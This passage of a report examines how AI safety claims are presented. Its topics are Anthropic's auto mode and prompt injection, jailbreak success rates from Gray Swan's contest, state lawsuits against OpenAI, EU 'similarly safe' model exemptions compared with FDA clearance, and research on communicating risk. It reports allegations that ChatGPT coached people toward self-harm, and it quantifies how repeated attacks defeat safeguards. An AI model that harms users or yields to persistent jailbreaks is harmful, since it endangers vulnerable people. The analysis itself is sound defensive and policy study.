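Anthropic states near the end of the announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, wrote in a tweet quoted by the programmer Simon Willison that "we should have called this post 'defeating the lethal trifecta'". The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, is exposed to untrusted material and can send information out. "Defeating" it is an absolute claim that 720 failed attempts don't support, so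 the tweet is a misreading of the result, though perhaps a half-joking one. Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem.

### What happens when attackers try again

As with the stolen login codes in CAISI's tests, a low success rate per attempt can still give a persistent attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, puts the chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse at 1.4% per attempt. The table compares this rate with the lowest and highest bounds for auto mode, rounded to 0.4% and 4%.

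| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 4% | 34% | 87% | 98% |

At a success rate of 1.4% per attempt, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. For biological misuse, where Gray Swan gives Astra a rate of 2.9%, an attacker would need only about 24 attempts for the same chance.

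The calculation fails if some attackers or attacks are much better than others. In the extreme case, if 1.4% of attackers succeeded every time and the rest never did, the share who succeeded would still be 1.4% after 50 attempts each.

Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026 suggests that differences between attackers matter a lot. Its 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. If every message had an independent 2.8% chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. But only 1,179 participants, or 26%, succeeded even once, and they averaged 133 successes each. Some of the others may have given up after a few messages, but differences in skill and in the models they attacked probably matter too.

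The average therefore overstates what a typical participant could do and understates what the best ones could. The best participants matter more to a company that wants to keep out determined attackers, particularly if those participants share their methods.

GPT-6.1 Terra had the lowest failure rate in the contest, 0.3%. If participants had divided their messages evenly among the 26 models, about 660 attacks on it would have succeeded.

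### How some buyers responded

Anthropic's announcement names Adobe, Nuro, Gusto and Garner Health as companies where teams already used auto mode by default. The zero probably wasn't a factor in Gusto's decision, since the announcement includes data on Gusto's use of auto mode from mid-May and Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on July 17. Gusto said it adopted auto mode because constant permission requests were pushing engineers to switch off the checks altogether, so the relevant comparison was between auto mode and no checks.

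At least two of these customers added their own restrictions. According to the software vendor Hyrax, Garner Health configured auto mode to block actions that communicate with other people, such as sending Slack messages. Gusto sends its agents' connections to outside tools through a separate system that inspects prompts before auto mode evaluates anything.

This is sensible, because a buyer's risks can fall outside the seller's test. A mistaken Slack message can cause trouble without an attacker, so a perfect score on prompt injection is irrelevant to it. Gusto and Garner Health also acted much like the product and policy staff interviewed by Hardy and colleagues, who seldom relied on scores alone. But Anthropic chose these companies as success stories, and they have engineers who can add controls. A small school or clinic may have to accept a product's default settings.

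The announcement's figures matter more when a feature is on by default. Anthropic initially left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change, but switched most other subscribers to it unless they had chosen a different setting. Customers who never read the announcement still depend on the company's judgement that the tests were good enough.

### Eight states sue over safety claims

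On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts for allegedly breaking consumer protection laws. *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune, reports the states' allegations that ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or harm others, and that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The states have yet to prove any of this in court.

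The safety claims that Arkansas and Nebraska allege were deceptive are absolute. Arkansas's attorney general, Tim Griffin, said OpenAI had represented that ChatGPT "was safe" while knowing it had significant risks (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). Nebraska's suit claims that OpenAI misled the public into believing ChatGPT was a safe tool (KVSH, 2026, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*).

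OpenAI's October 2025 announcement could help either side. The states could cite the August model's 27% score on hard mental health cases as evidence that the company knew of serious weaknesses. OpenAI could answer that it published the score, explained the test and disclosed that failures remained. Under US consumer protection law, the overall impression a company gives generally matters, so an accurate percentage would not necessarily be a sufficient defense.

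Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states are seeking changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties and damages. Arkansas is asking for $10,000 per violation, plus another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person. It also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work.

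The allegations may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a teen version of ChatGPT with stronger protections. The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media, which reviews technology for families, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

OpenAI responded that it has built protections for young users into ChatGPT, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and will keep improving them. In CP24's copy of the AP story, *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying it’s hurting kids* (2026), the company also calls for policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". In *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI concedes that "no system can be perfect" but describes its protections as "industry-leading" and says many other AI products lack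 them. That defence is also relative, since ChatGPT could have better protections than its competitors and still be unsafe for some teenagers.

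## Rules that accept a product because it is as safe as another

OpenAI compared itself with other companies to defend its reputation. Under some regulations, a company can use a comparison to skip part of the safety assessment, by showing that its product is about as safe as an existing one. The European Union has such a rule for advanced AI models, and the United States has had one for medical devices since 1976.

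### The EU's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control over a model. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply, although following it is not conclusive proof. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the safety chapter, which the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed by August, but Meta had not, according to a talk by Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI (*The EU Code of Practice*, 2025).

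The Code asks less of a developer whose model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer makes the comparison separately for each risk. A reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication, or it has been through the Code's full assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and the EU's AI Office must have received a report.
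- The developer knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a developer's own models, and for another company's model if the developer has all the information a full assessment would require, including the model's weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then meet three more:

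- The developer doesn't foresee any materially different way for it to cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Developers may disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
- It has no known differences, for example in its safeguards, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk.

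A model can meet the first condition for a "safe" reference model without any assessment under the Code. In a statement reproduced on Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting listed OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the advanced models already on the EU market. All three meet the condition this way. Yet OpenAI had described o3 as "on the cusp" of helping novices create biological threats, and Anthropic had not been able to rule out that Opus 4 needed the company's ASL-3 protections. The third condition could still disqualify either model, but the developer makes that judgement first.

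The other route also relies on the developer's judgement. The AI Office must have received the report but need not have agreed with it. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk and may express an estimate as a word such as "moderate". A model could therefore count as "similarly safe" because it resembles one whose risk the same company called moderate.

Benchmarks can also make two models look more alike than they are. If both get nearly every question right, the test can't show which is more capable. Anthropic had already run into this problem in its tests of automated research. The condition about known differences helps only if the developer has noticed the difference in some other way.

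### What the developer is spared

| Duty | Most models covered by the Code | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation before release | Required, unless no qualified evaluator can be found | Not required for that risk |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | Required | Not required for that risk |
| Updated report to the AI Office every six months | Required for a developer's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if similarly safe for every identified risk |
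| Public summary of the report | Required where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required |

The developer must still identify the model's risks, decide whether they are acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report that explains how the reference model and the new model each meet their conditions.

Campos explains the purpose with Anthropic's model families. If Anthropic trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, shows that Opus is safe and gives the two smaller models similar safeguards, it can put most of its effort into assessing Opus. This is sensible because a full assessment of Haiku would probably repeat much of the work done on Opus.

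But the exemptions mostly remove checks by outsiders. A buyer might not learn that a developer used them for a model, or which model was the reference, because the developer gives its justification to the AI Office and does not have to publish a summary. That also makes it hard for the public to find out how often companies use the exemptions.

The Code has another relative exemption, for security. Developers don't have to follow its rules on protecting a model from theft if the model is less capable than a model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. However, the Code doesn't require the downloadable model to be safe. If a company released a dangerous model by mistake, other developers could stop applying the Code's security measures to their less capable models.

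### Guidance and interpretation since 2025

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a developer could write the provision into its policy. It describes reference models as having "established safety records", but its criteria, like the Code's, accept models on the market before July 10, 2025 without requiring such a record. The draft also narrows the third condition. A developer would look for signs of unacceptable risk in monitoring and incident reports, while the Code covers any reasonable grounds, which could include a new laboratory result. METR warns that its example may not fully follow the Code.

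A copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says the reference model must have "already been shown to comply with the Code". This misreads the Code, because an older model can qualify without anyone showing that it complies. A reader would wrongly conclude that every comparison starts from a model that has passed the Code's assessment.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's rules on who inside a company is responsible for risk. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and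 copyright obligations* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told companies to use the Code's "marginal-risk" clauses, which concern competitors' unsafe systems, only in exceptional circumstances.

Developers therefore have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a "negligible" margin or a "minor" increase. The AI Office may issue guidance on such terms and will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that the Office is enforcing rules whose definitions still depend partly on the companies, and proposes a public taxonomy that would make the companies' choices visible without dictating them. For this provision, a developer could disclose which benchmarks it used and how large an increase it considered minor.

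### How the US clears medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) "clears" most medical devices that need its review for the market through a process called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate. Both must have the same intended use, and if the technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

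The riskiest devices, such as implanted pacemakers, go through a separate process called approval. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical evidence. A third route, De Novo, is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

Of the 903 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list up to August 2024, 877 (97%) had come through 510(k) clearance and 22 through De Novo, according to research reported by RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists.

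The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review the 510(k) process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the institute concluded that clearance is not a determination that a device is safe or effective. Reviewers mostly assess similarity, and nobody had systematically assessed the first predicates, which were devices on sale before the 1976 law. The EU Code has the same weakness because it accepts models that were on the market before July 2025. The institute recommended replacing the 510(k) process, which it said could not establish whether devices were safe, but it did not conclude that cleared devices were generally unsafe.

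Evidence about whether AI devices improve patients' health is also limited. A team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that only three of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved had been tested for this, according to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. The others may still work. More than three quarters of the cleared devices are for radiology, where a manufacturer can test how accurately software reads a scan without following patients, but accurate readings don't always lead to better treatment.

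### How small differences add up

A cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next one, so comparisons can form long chains. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the AI devices originated from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology, although few recalls appeared to involve the AI components.

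Suppose a regulator accepts any product that is up to 10% riskier than the last. If the original risk is r₀ and every product uses the full allowance, the risk after n steps is:

risk = r₀ × 1.1ⁿ

| Product | Compared with the previous product | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| First successor | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| Third successor | 1.33% | 1.10% |
| Seventh successor | 1.95% | 1.10% |
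| Tenth successor | 2.59% | 1.10% |

After seven steps, the risk has nearly doubled, even though every product passed. If each manufacturer had to compare its product with the original, the risk could never exceed 1.10%.

Small increases in risk are also hard to detect. A tester would need about 163,000 trials of each product to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a failure rate of 1.1% from one of 1.0% at the usual 5% significance level. Distinguishing the seventh successor from the original would take only about 2,500 trials of each. A regulator who sees only comparisons between each product and its predecessor could therefore receive seven accurate reports of "no significant difference" while the risk almost doubled.

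The 10% is an assumption, and real products can also become safer. If each one were 10% less risky than the last, seven steps would cut the risk by more than half. Random differences in both directions would partly cancel out. The danger is greatest when something consistently raises risk, such as pressure to add features or use a device for harder tasks.

### Limits on drift in the EU text

The most important limit is that a model released after the Code's publication must have completed the full assessment before it can serve as a reference. A "similarly safe" model that skipped parts of the assessment therefore probably can't be the reference for another model. The Code doesn't say so explicitly, and a company might argue that the reduced process still counts as a full one. On the stricter reading, every reference model must have been either fully assessed or on the market before July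 2025.

The benchmark condition also limits use of the provision, because a new flagship model will normally outscore its predecessor and so need its own full assessment. Risk can still rise with each new flagship, but only if the developer judges the higher level acceptable. The developer can't justify the increase by calling it a small difference from the last model.

Developers must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information about the reference. For instance, a developer shouldn't treat a slightly lower but very uncertain score as proof that its model is no more capable than the reference. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be.

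If a reference model loses its status, a developer that relied on it has six months to find another reference or complete the assessments it skipped. Six months is a long time in AI development, but the US system for medical devices is more permissive. A device can remain a valid predicate after its maker voluntarily withdraws it, unless the FDA removed it from the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded.

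| | EU Code | US clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the product qualifies | The developer, which must justify its decision to the AI Office | The FDA |
| Starting products accepted without a new assessment | Models on the market before July 10, 2025 | Devices on the market before May 28, 1976 |
| Can the new product be the next reference? | Probably not, if it skipped parts of the assessment | Yes |
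| If the reference loses its status | A new reference or a full assessment within six months | Earlier clearances do not automatically lapse |

The EU limits drift more strictly than the FDA does, but the FDA checks each comparison before the product goes on sale, which the AI Office doesn't have to do.

### When "cleared" becomes "approved"

Under US regulations, any claim that suggests a device is officially approved because it received 510(k) clearance is misleading and counts as misbranding. The EU Code's safety chapter has no comparable rule for advertising a "similarly safe" model.

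Writers still confuse approval with other kinds of FDA authorization. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide on a technology vendor's site, uses "FDA-Approved" in its title for 1,614 devices, most of which reached the market through clearance. The title is a documented misreading, though the guide's summary correctly calls the devices "authorized for marketing" and its description distinguishes 510(k) from De Novo. Even RAPS, which serves regulatory specialists, referred to "22 de novo approvals". AuntMinnie was more careful, writing that the FDA had "either cleared or approved" the devices.

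Many people also overestimate what approval means. Schwartz and Woloshin surveyed 2,944 American adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). They found that 39% thought the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs and 25% thought it approved only drugs without serious side effects.

Schwartz and Woloshin's study was also an experiment in which participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, only one of which had evidence of preventing heart attacks. The drug with evidence was chosen by 59% of participants who got no explanation of the limits of approval and 71% of those who got a short one. The explanation helped, but more than a quarter of those who got it still chose the other drug.

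The survey concerned drugs, so it can't show how many people misunderstand device clearance. But it suggests that calling a device "cleared" instead of "approved" would not be enough to prevent misunderstanding. Someone who believes that approval guarantees safety could easily believe the same of clearance, even though clearance requires less evidence.

### The case for equivalence

The FDA rejected the Institute of Medicine's recommendation to replace the 510(k) process. Jeffrey Shuren, who led its device centre, said in 2011 that the agency should improve the process rather than eliminate it. Clearance is faster and cheaper than approval. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days of review time, compared with 180 for an approval that doesn't need an advisory panel, and the standard fee is 4.5% of the approval fee. If every small software update needed a new clinical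 trial, manufacturers might delay or skip useful improvements.

Equivalence also lets regulators use evidence that a new trial could not provide. By the rule of three, a trial of 300 patients with no serious injuries can't rule out an injury rate of 1%. A million uses of a similar, older device could reveal much rarer harms. But this works only if somebody recorded how often the older device caused harm, and if the new one is similar in the ways that affect safety.

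In 2018, the FDA acknowledged the problem of old predicates. It said nearly a fifth of clearances relied on one more than ten years old, and it proposed encouraging manufacturers to use newer ones. Newer predicates may reflect better technology, but they don't prevent drift if each was itself cleared by comparison with an earlier device.

The MIT-led team suggests keeping clearance but requiring evidence in stages, according to epocrates, a medical information service. Manufacturers would test a device on representative past data before clearance, study it in clinical use around the time of clearance and run trials of patient outcomes afterwards. A device could still reach the market through comparison with another device, but its maker would later have to measure its effects directly. By contrast, the EU Code removes the duty to give independent evaluators free access after release for "similarly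 safe" AI models.

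## What experiments show about presenting risk

Schwartz and Woloshin found that a short explanation of drug approval changed which drug people chose. Many other researchers in medicine, climate science and official statistics have shown people the same facts in different formats and compared their answers. Experiments on AI are newer and mostly address different questions.

Researchers often report the effect of a format as a standardised difference. This is the gap between two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If an effect is 0.5 and the answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher-scoring group will outscore a random person from the other about 64% of the time.

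### Ratios and differences

Doctors can state the same benefit as a relative reduction, an absolute reduction or a number needed to treat. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* summarises a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, who combined 83 comparisons of these and other formats from 35 studies. In the table, a positive number means the format named first scored higher.

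| Comparison | How well people understood it | How large the benefit seemed | How persuasive it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction against number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction against number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

People understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, although the confidence interval (−0.39 to 0.43) is also consistent with a moderate difference in either direction. But relative reductions made the same benefit seem larger and were more persuasive. So a reader may understand what "80% fewer harmful responses" means and still overestimate the improvement.

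Akl and colleagues found no differences between health professionals and consumers. Scientific American's *Knowing Your Chances* reports that 91% of Danish general practitioners would recommend a drug when they saw its relative benefit, but only 63% would recommend the same drug when they saw its absolute benefit.

Some professionals mistake a ratio for an absolute number. *Making sense of health statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2009) describes a study of 150 gynaecologists. A third of them misunderstood the claim that breast cancer screening reduces deaths by 25%. Most of that third thought screening would save 250 of every 1,000 women, when the best estimate was about 1 in 1,000.

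Of the formats tested, participants understood the number needed to treat least well. That is a reason to be cautious about its AI equivalent, the number of uses per harmful output avoided, even though it is an absolute measure.

Presenting benefits as relative changes and harms as absolute ones can mislead people even when every figure is accurate. Scientific American describes a leaflet on hormone replacement therapy which said the treatment cut the risk of colorectal cancer by "up to more than 50 percent" and might raise the risk of breast cancer by 0.6 percent, or six in 1,000. The 50 percent benefit amounted to fewer than six cases in 1,000, so the treatment caused more cancers than it prevented. In a 2003 study, 60 of 80 women concluded the opposite from the leaflet. An AI company could mislead people in the same way by reporting its improvements as percentage reductions in failures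 and its setbacks in percentage points.

### The 1995 pill warning

In October 1995, the British Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that the newest contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a blood clot. Gigerenzer explains that about 1 in 7,000 women on the previous generation of pills had a clot, compared with 2 in 7,000 on the new ones. About 7,000 women would therefore have had to switch back to prevent one clot.

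Many women stopped taking the pill altogether, and the scare led to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. According to Scientific American, pregnancy and abortion raise the risk of clots more than the new pills did.

Gigerenzer argues that the absolute figure would have prevented the panic. This is plausible, but the episode was not an experiment. No comparable group of women heard "one more in 7,000", so nobody knows how many would have kept taking the pill. The committee also made an emergency announcement to the media, which could have frightened people whatever number it gave. The "1 in 7,000" figure is also incomplete, because neither account gives the period in which the clots occurred.

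### Percentages and frequencies

Akl and colleagues also found that, in studies of diagnostic and screening tests, people understood natural frequencies better than percentages (effect size 0.69). Natural frequencies are counts from one starting group. In Scientific American's example of breast cancer screening, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 9 of those 10 test positive. About 89 of the 990 women without cancer also test positive, so only 9 of the 98 women with a positive result have cancer.

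When 160 gynaecologists saw the same facts as percentages, only 21% correctly picked "about one in 10". After they learned to convert the percentages into frequencies, 87% did. The training may have helped in other ways too, but doctors also did better with frequencies in a comparison without training. One of 21 obstetricians correctly interpreted a prenatal test from percentages, compared with 13 of 20 who saw frequencies.

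Frequencies may help less when readers don't have to combine several numbers. *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries* reports a randomised trial in Croatia in which 245 students and consumers read treatment results as percentages or frequencies, and neither group understood them better. However, *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2009) concluded from a trial about statins that natural frequencies were probably the best way to present a treatment's effects.

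For AI, frequencies are most likely to help with results that have several steps. A company could use the figures Yu and colleagues used for Claude 3 Haiku to write that about 500 of every million conversations include a request involving self-harm and that the model fails to refuse 11 of them. This is easier to follow than two percentages the reader has to multiply.

### Words with and without numbers

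Anthropic's risk ratings use words alone. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, officially defines its probability words as numerical ranges. For example, "very likely" means more than 90% and "unlikely" means less than 33%.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether the public understands the IPCC's probability terms as the panel defines them. Almost 11,000 people, in 17 languages, read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One group had access to the panel's table of definitions, while the other saw the numerical range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

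In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought estimates closer to the official meanings and reduced disagreement between readers. It also made interpretations of the words more similar across languages.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) gives figures from an experiment by Budescu and colleagues. On average, 40% of answers were consistent with the guidelines when the numerical range was in the text, compared with 27% when people had only a link to the table. People clicked the link about one time in eight.

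Wintle and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which 924 volunteers read sentences from US intelligence reports. They measured how much each person's probability range for a phrase overlapped with the official range. For example, if the official range for "very unlikely" is 5% to 20% and a reader thinks it means 1% to 15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%.

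The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the range followed in brackets. Putting the range in a linked table or a pop-up note helped much less. In a pilot, only 4 of 12 people noticed the pop-up. A developer that defines "very low" in an appendix should expect most readers to miss the definition.

Pulling estimates towards 50% makes small risks seem larger. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people took "rare" to mean a 10% risk on average. In European drug leaflets, a "rare" side effect affects fewer than one person in 1,000. If readers interpret Anthropic's words the same way, "very low" could suggest a much greater chance of catastrophe than the company intends, so verbal ratings don't necessarily make people feel too safe.

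Budescu also recommends changing the official ranges to match how people normally use the words. Ranges derived from American answers matched about 40% of Australian and British answers, compared with 26% for the panel's own ranges. The change would be less useful for catastrophes, because people use "very unlikely" for a wider range of probabilities than the panel does. A scale built on ordinary usage would make it even harder to distinguish one in 1,000 from one in a million.

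Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66% to 90% at the European Food Safety Authority, 66% to 100% at the IPCC and 60% to 90% at NATO. If the range appears next to the word, readers don't need to know which scale is being used.

### Do ranges cost trust?

Developers and journalists may leave out uncertainty because they expect it to make readers distrust the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people, using statistics about unemployment, migration, climate and tigers. Some participants saw only an estimate. Others also saw a numerical range or a sentence saying the figure could be higher or lower. The table gives the combined effects, compared with the estimate alone.

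| | Numerical range | Statement in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 0.43 | 0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving the uncertainty as a numerical range reduced trust in the number only slightly and had no clear effect on trust in the source. Describing the uncertainty in words reduced trust more, perhaps because the description set no limit on it. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't make the number seem less certain.

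Van der Bles and colleagues also ran an experiment on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article. Some read that unemployment had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". These readers noticed the extra uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in the statisticians did not change significantly. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found similar results using COVID-19 statistics with 10,519 people. Giving a range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but had no effect on trust in the source.

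These ranges were mostly narrow, whereas the top of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 11 times the bottom. One of the online experiments did include an interval that wide. Participants read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, and some also saw "range between 17,000 and 215,000", which hardly changed their trust in the number. Writing the interval as "±99,000" reduced trust by roughly 0.35, but a later experiment on migration found no significant loss of trust with either format.

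This is reassuring for a journalist who wants to print METR's interval, but less so for anyone who wants readers to use it. Someone who understands that the true fall could be as low as 17,000 or as high as 215,000 should rely much less on the figure of 116,000. In another of the experiments, halving or doubling the range had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. They apparently noticed the range without paying much attention to its width. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that, without context, people may not have known whether it was wide or narrow.

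Ranges can also confuse people. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes small focus groups in which women looked at a graph showing how much breast cancer screening reduces deaths, with a confidence interval. The interval confused women in the less-educated groups and lowered their trust in the information. Women in the more-educated groups accepted the interval more readily and generally wanted patients to see it.

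Even trained readers can make mistakes when they compare two intervals. Suppose one model fails on 80 of 1,000 prompts and another on 55 of a separate set of 1,000.

| | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 8.0% | 6.3% to 9.7% |
| Second model | 5.5% | 4.1% to 6.9% |
| Difference | 2.5 points | 0.3 to 4.7 points |

The interval for the difference between the models excludes zero, even though the models' own intervals overlap. The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by the maximum amount in opposite directions, so the difference is more certain than the overlap suggests. A reader who sees only the overlap might conclude that the test found no real difference. A chart that shows the difference with its own interval prevents this mistake.

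Reports of AI results often give no interval. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined studies of AI in hiring and found that 21 of 28 sets of results were single numbers with no measure of variability.

### Fact boxes and cards

Schwartz and Woloshin, with their colleague Gilbert Welch, also ran randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a short table that gives the chance of each benefit and side effect with and without the drug. People who saw the box instead of the usual small print in drug advertisements had a better idea of how well the drugs worked.

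Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested the closest AI equivalent, a one-page card, in *Impact Assessment Card*. The card lists an AI system's uses, benefits, risks, safeguards and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read the card for one system and a longer report for the other, then wrote an email for or against each. One system let supermarket customers pay by face recognition, and the other read licence plates in a car park.

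| Group | Email quality out of 5, with report | With card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The improvements in quality are large, between about 0.9 and 1.3 standard deviations. Two of the paper's authors graded the emails without knowing which format the writer had used. The card was also more popular, especially with the public, 70% of whom preferred it.

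However, the graders gave high marks to emails that made a clear recommendation and supported it with specific arguments about risks, data and benefits. Someone could get full marks after badly misjudging how likely a risk was. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short card helps people write a better-argued email, but it can't show that they understood the size of the risk.

Brevity may have drawbacks. Bogucka and colleagues cite a test in which people without technical training found short model cards easier to understand than long ones, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading the short version. Some participants in their own study thought the card was too simple for complex decisions.

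Other tests of AI risk displays have relied more on participants' opinions, though people can find a display clear and still misunderstand it. In *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025), 140 people used either an interactive map of AI uses or a simpler display. Of those who used the map, 53% thought it gave a comprehensive view of risks, benefits and safeguards, compared with 32% of those who used the simpler display. In *RiskRAG* (2025), people rated a new risk report 4.17 for explaining risks in an easily understandable way, compared with 3.75 for the baseline report.

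*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) tested understanding more directly, using charts that explain how biased models reach their decisions. Charts that stated the model's output and the size and direction of each factor's influence improved comprehension by 0.68. They also made people slightly more likely to perceive the bias (0.22) and slightly less trusting (−0.26). The loss of trust was a good result because the models were biased. A company that judges its safety documents by how much they increase trust could choose the less informative version.

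### Grades, colours and labels

Grades and colours make comparison quick but can influence readers in ways the designer didn't intend. Research reviewed by Bogucka and colleagues found that red makes a risk seem greater, and that people have trouble telling whether orange or yellow means more danger. A buyer comparing neighbouring grades in those colours might not know which was worse.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents AI models' scores and grades for the risks covered by the EU's Code of Practice. In a small survey, users rated their agreement that they understood what the score represented at an average of 4.33 out of 5. They were less confident about interpreting grades without relying on colour (3.90). These are self-ratings, not test results, so high ratings don't show that users understood the scores correctly. Buyers could similarly feel sure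 of what AILuminate's "Very Good" meant even if most of them had never heard of the reference model.

People can report having seen a label when they did not. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), about 1,500 people talked to a chatbot about a policy issue after seeing an AI label, a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, or neither. Of those who saw the AI label, 97.8% remembered it, but 29.5% of the people who saw no label also reported having seen one. Almost everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, so some may have worked out what the label would have said.

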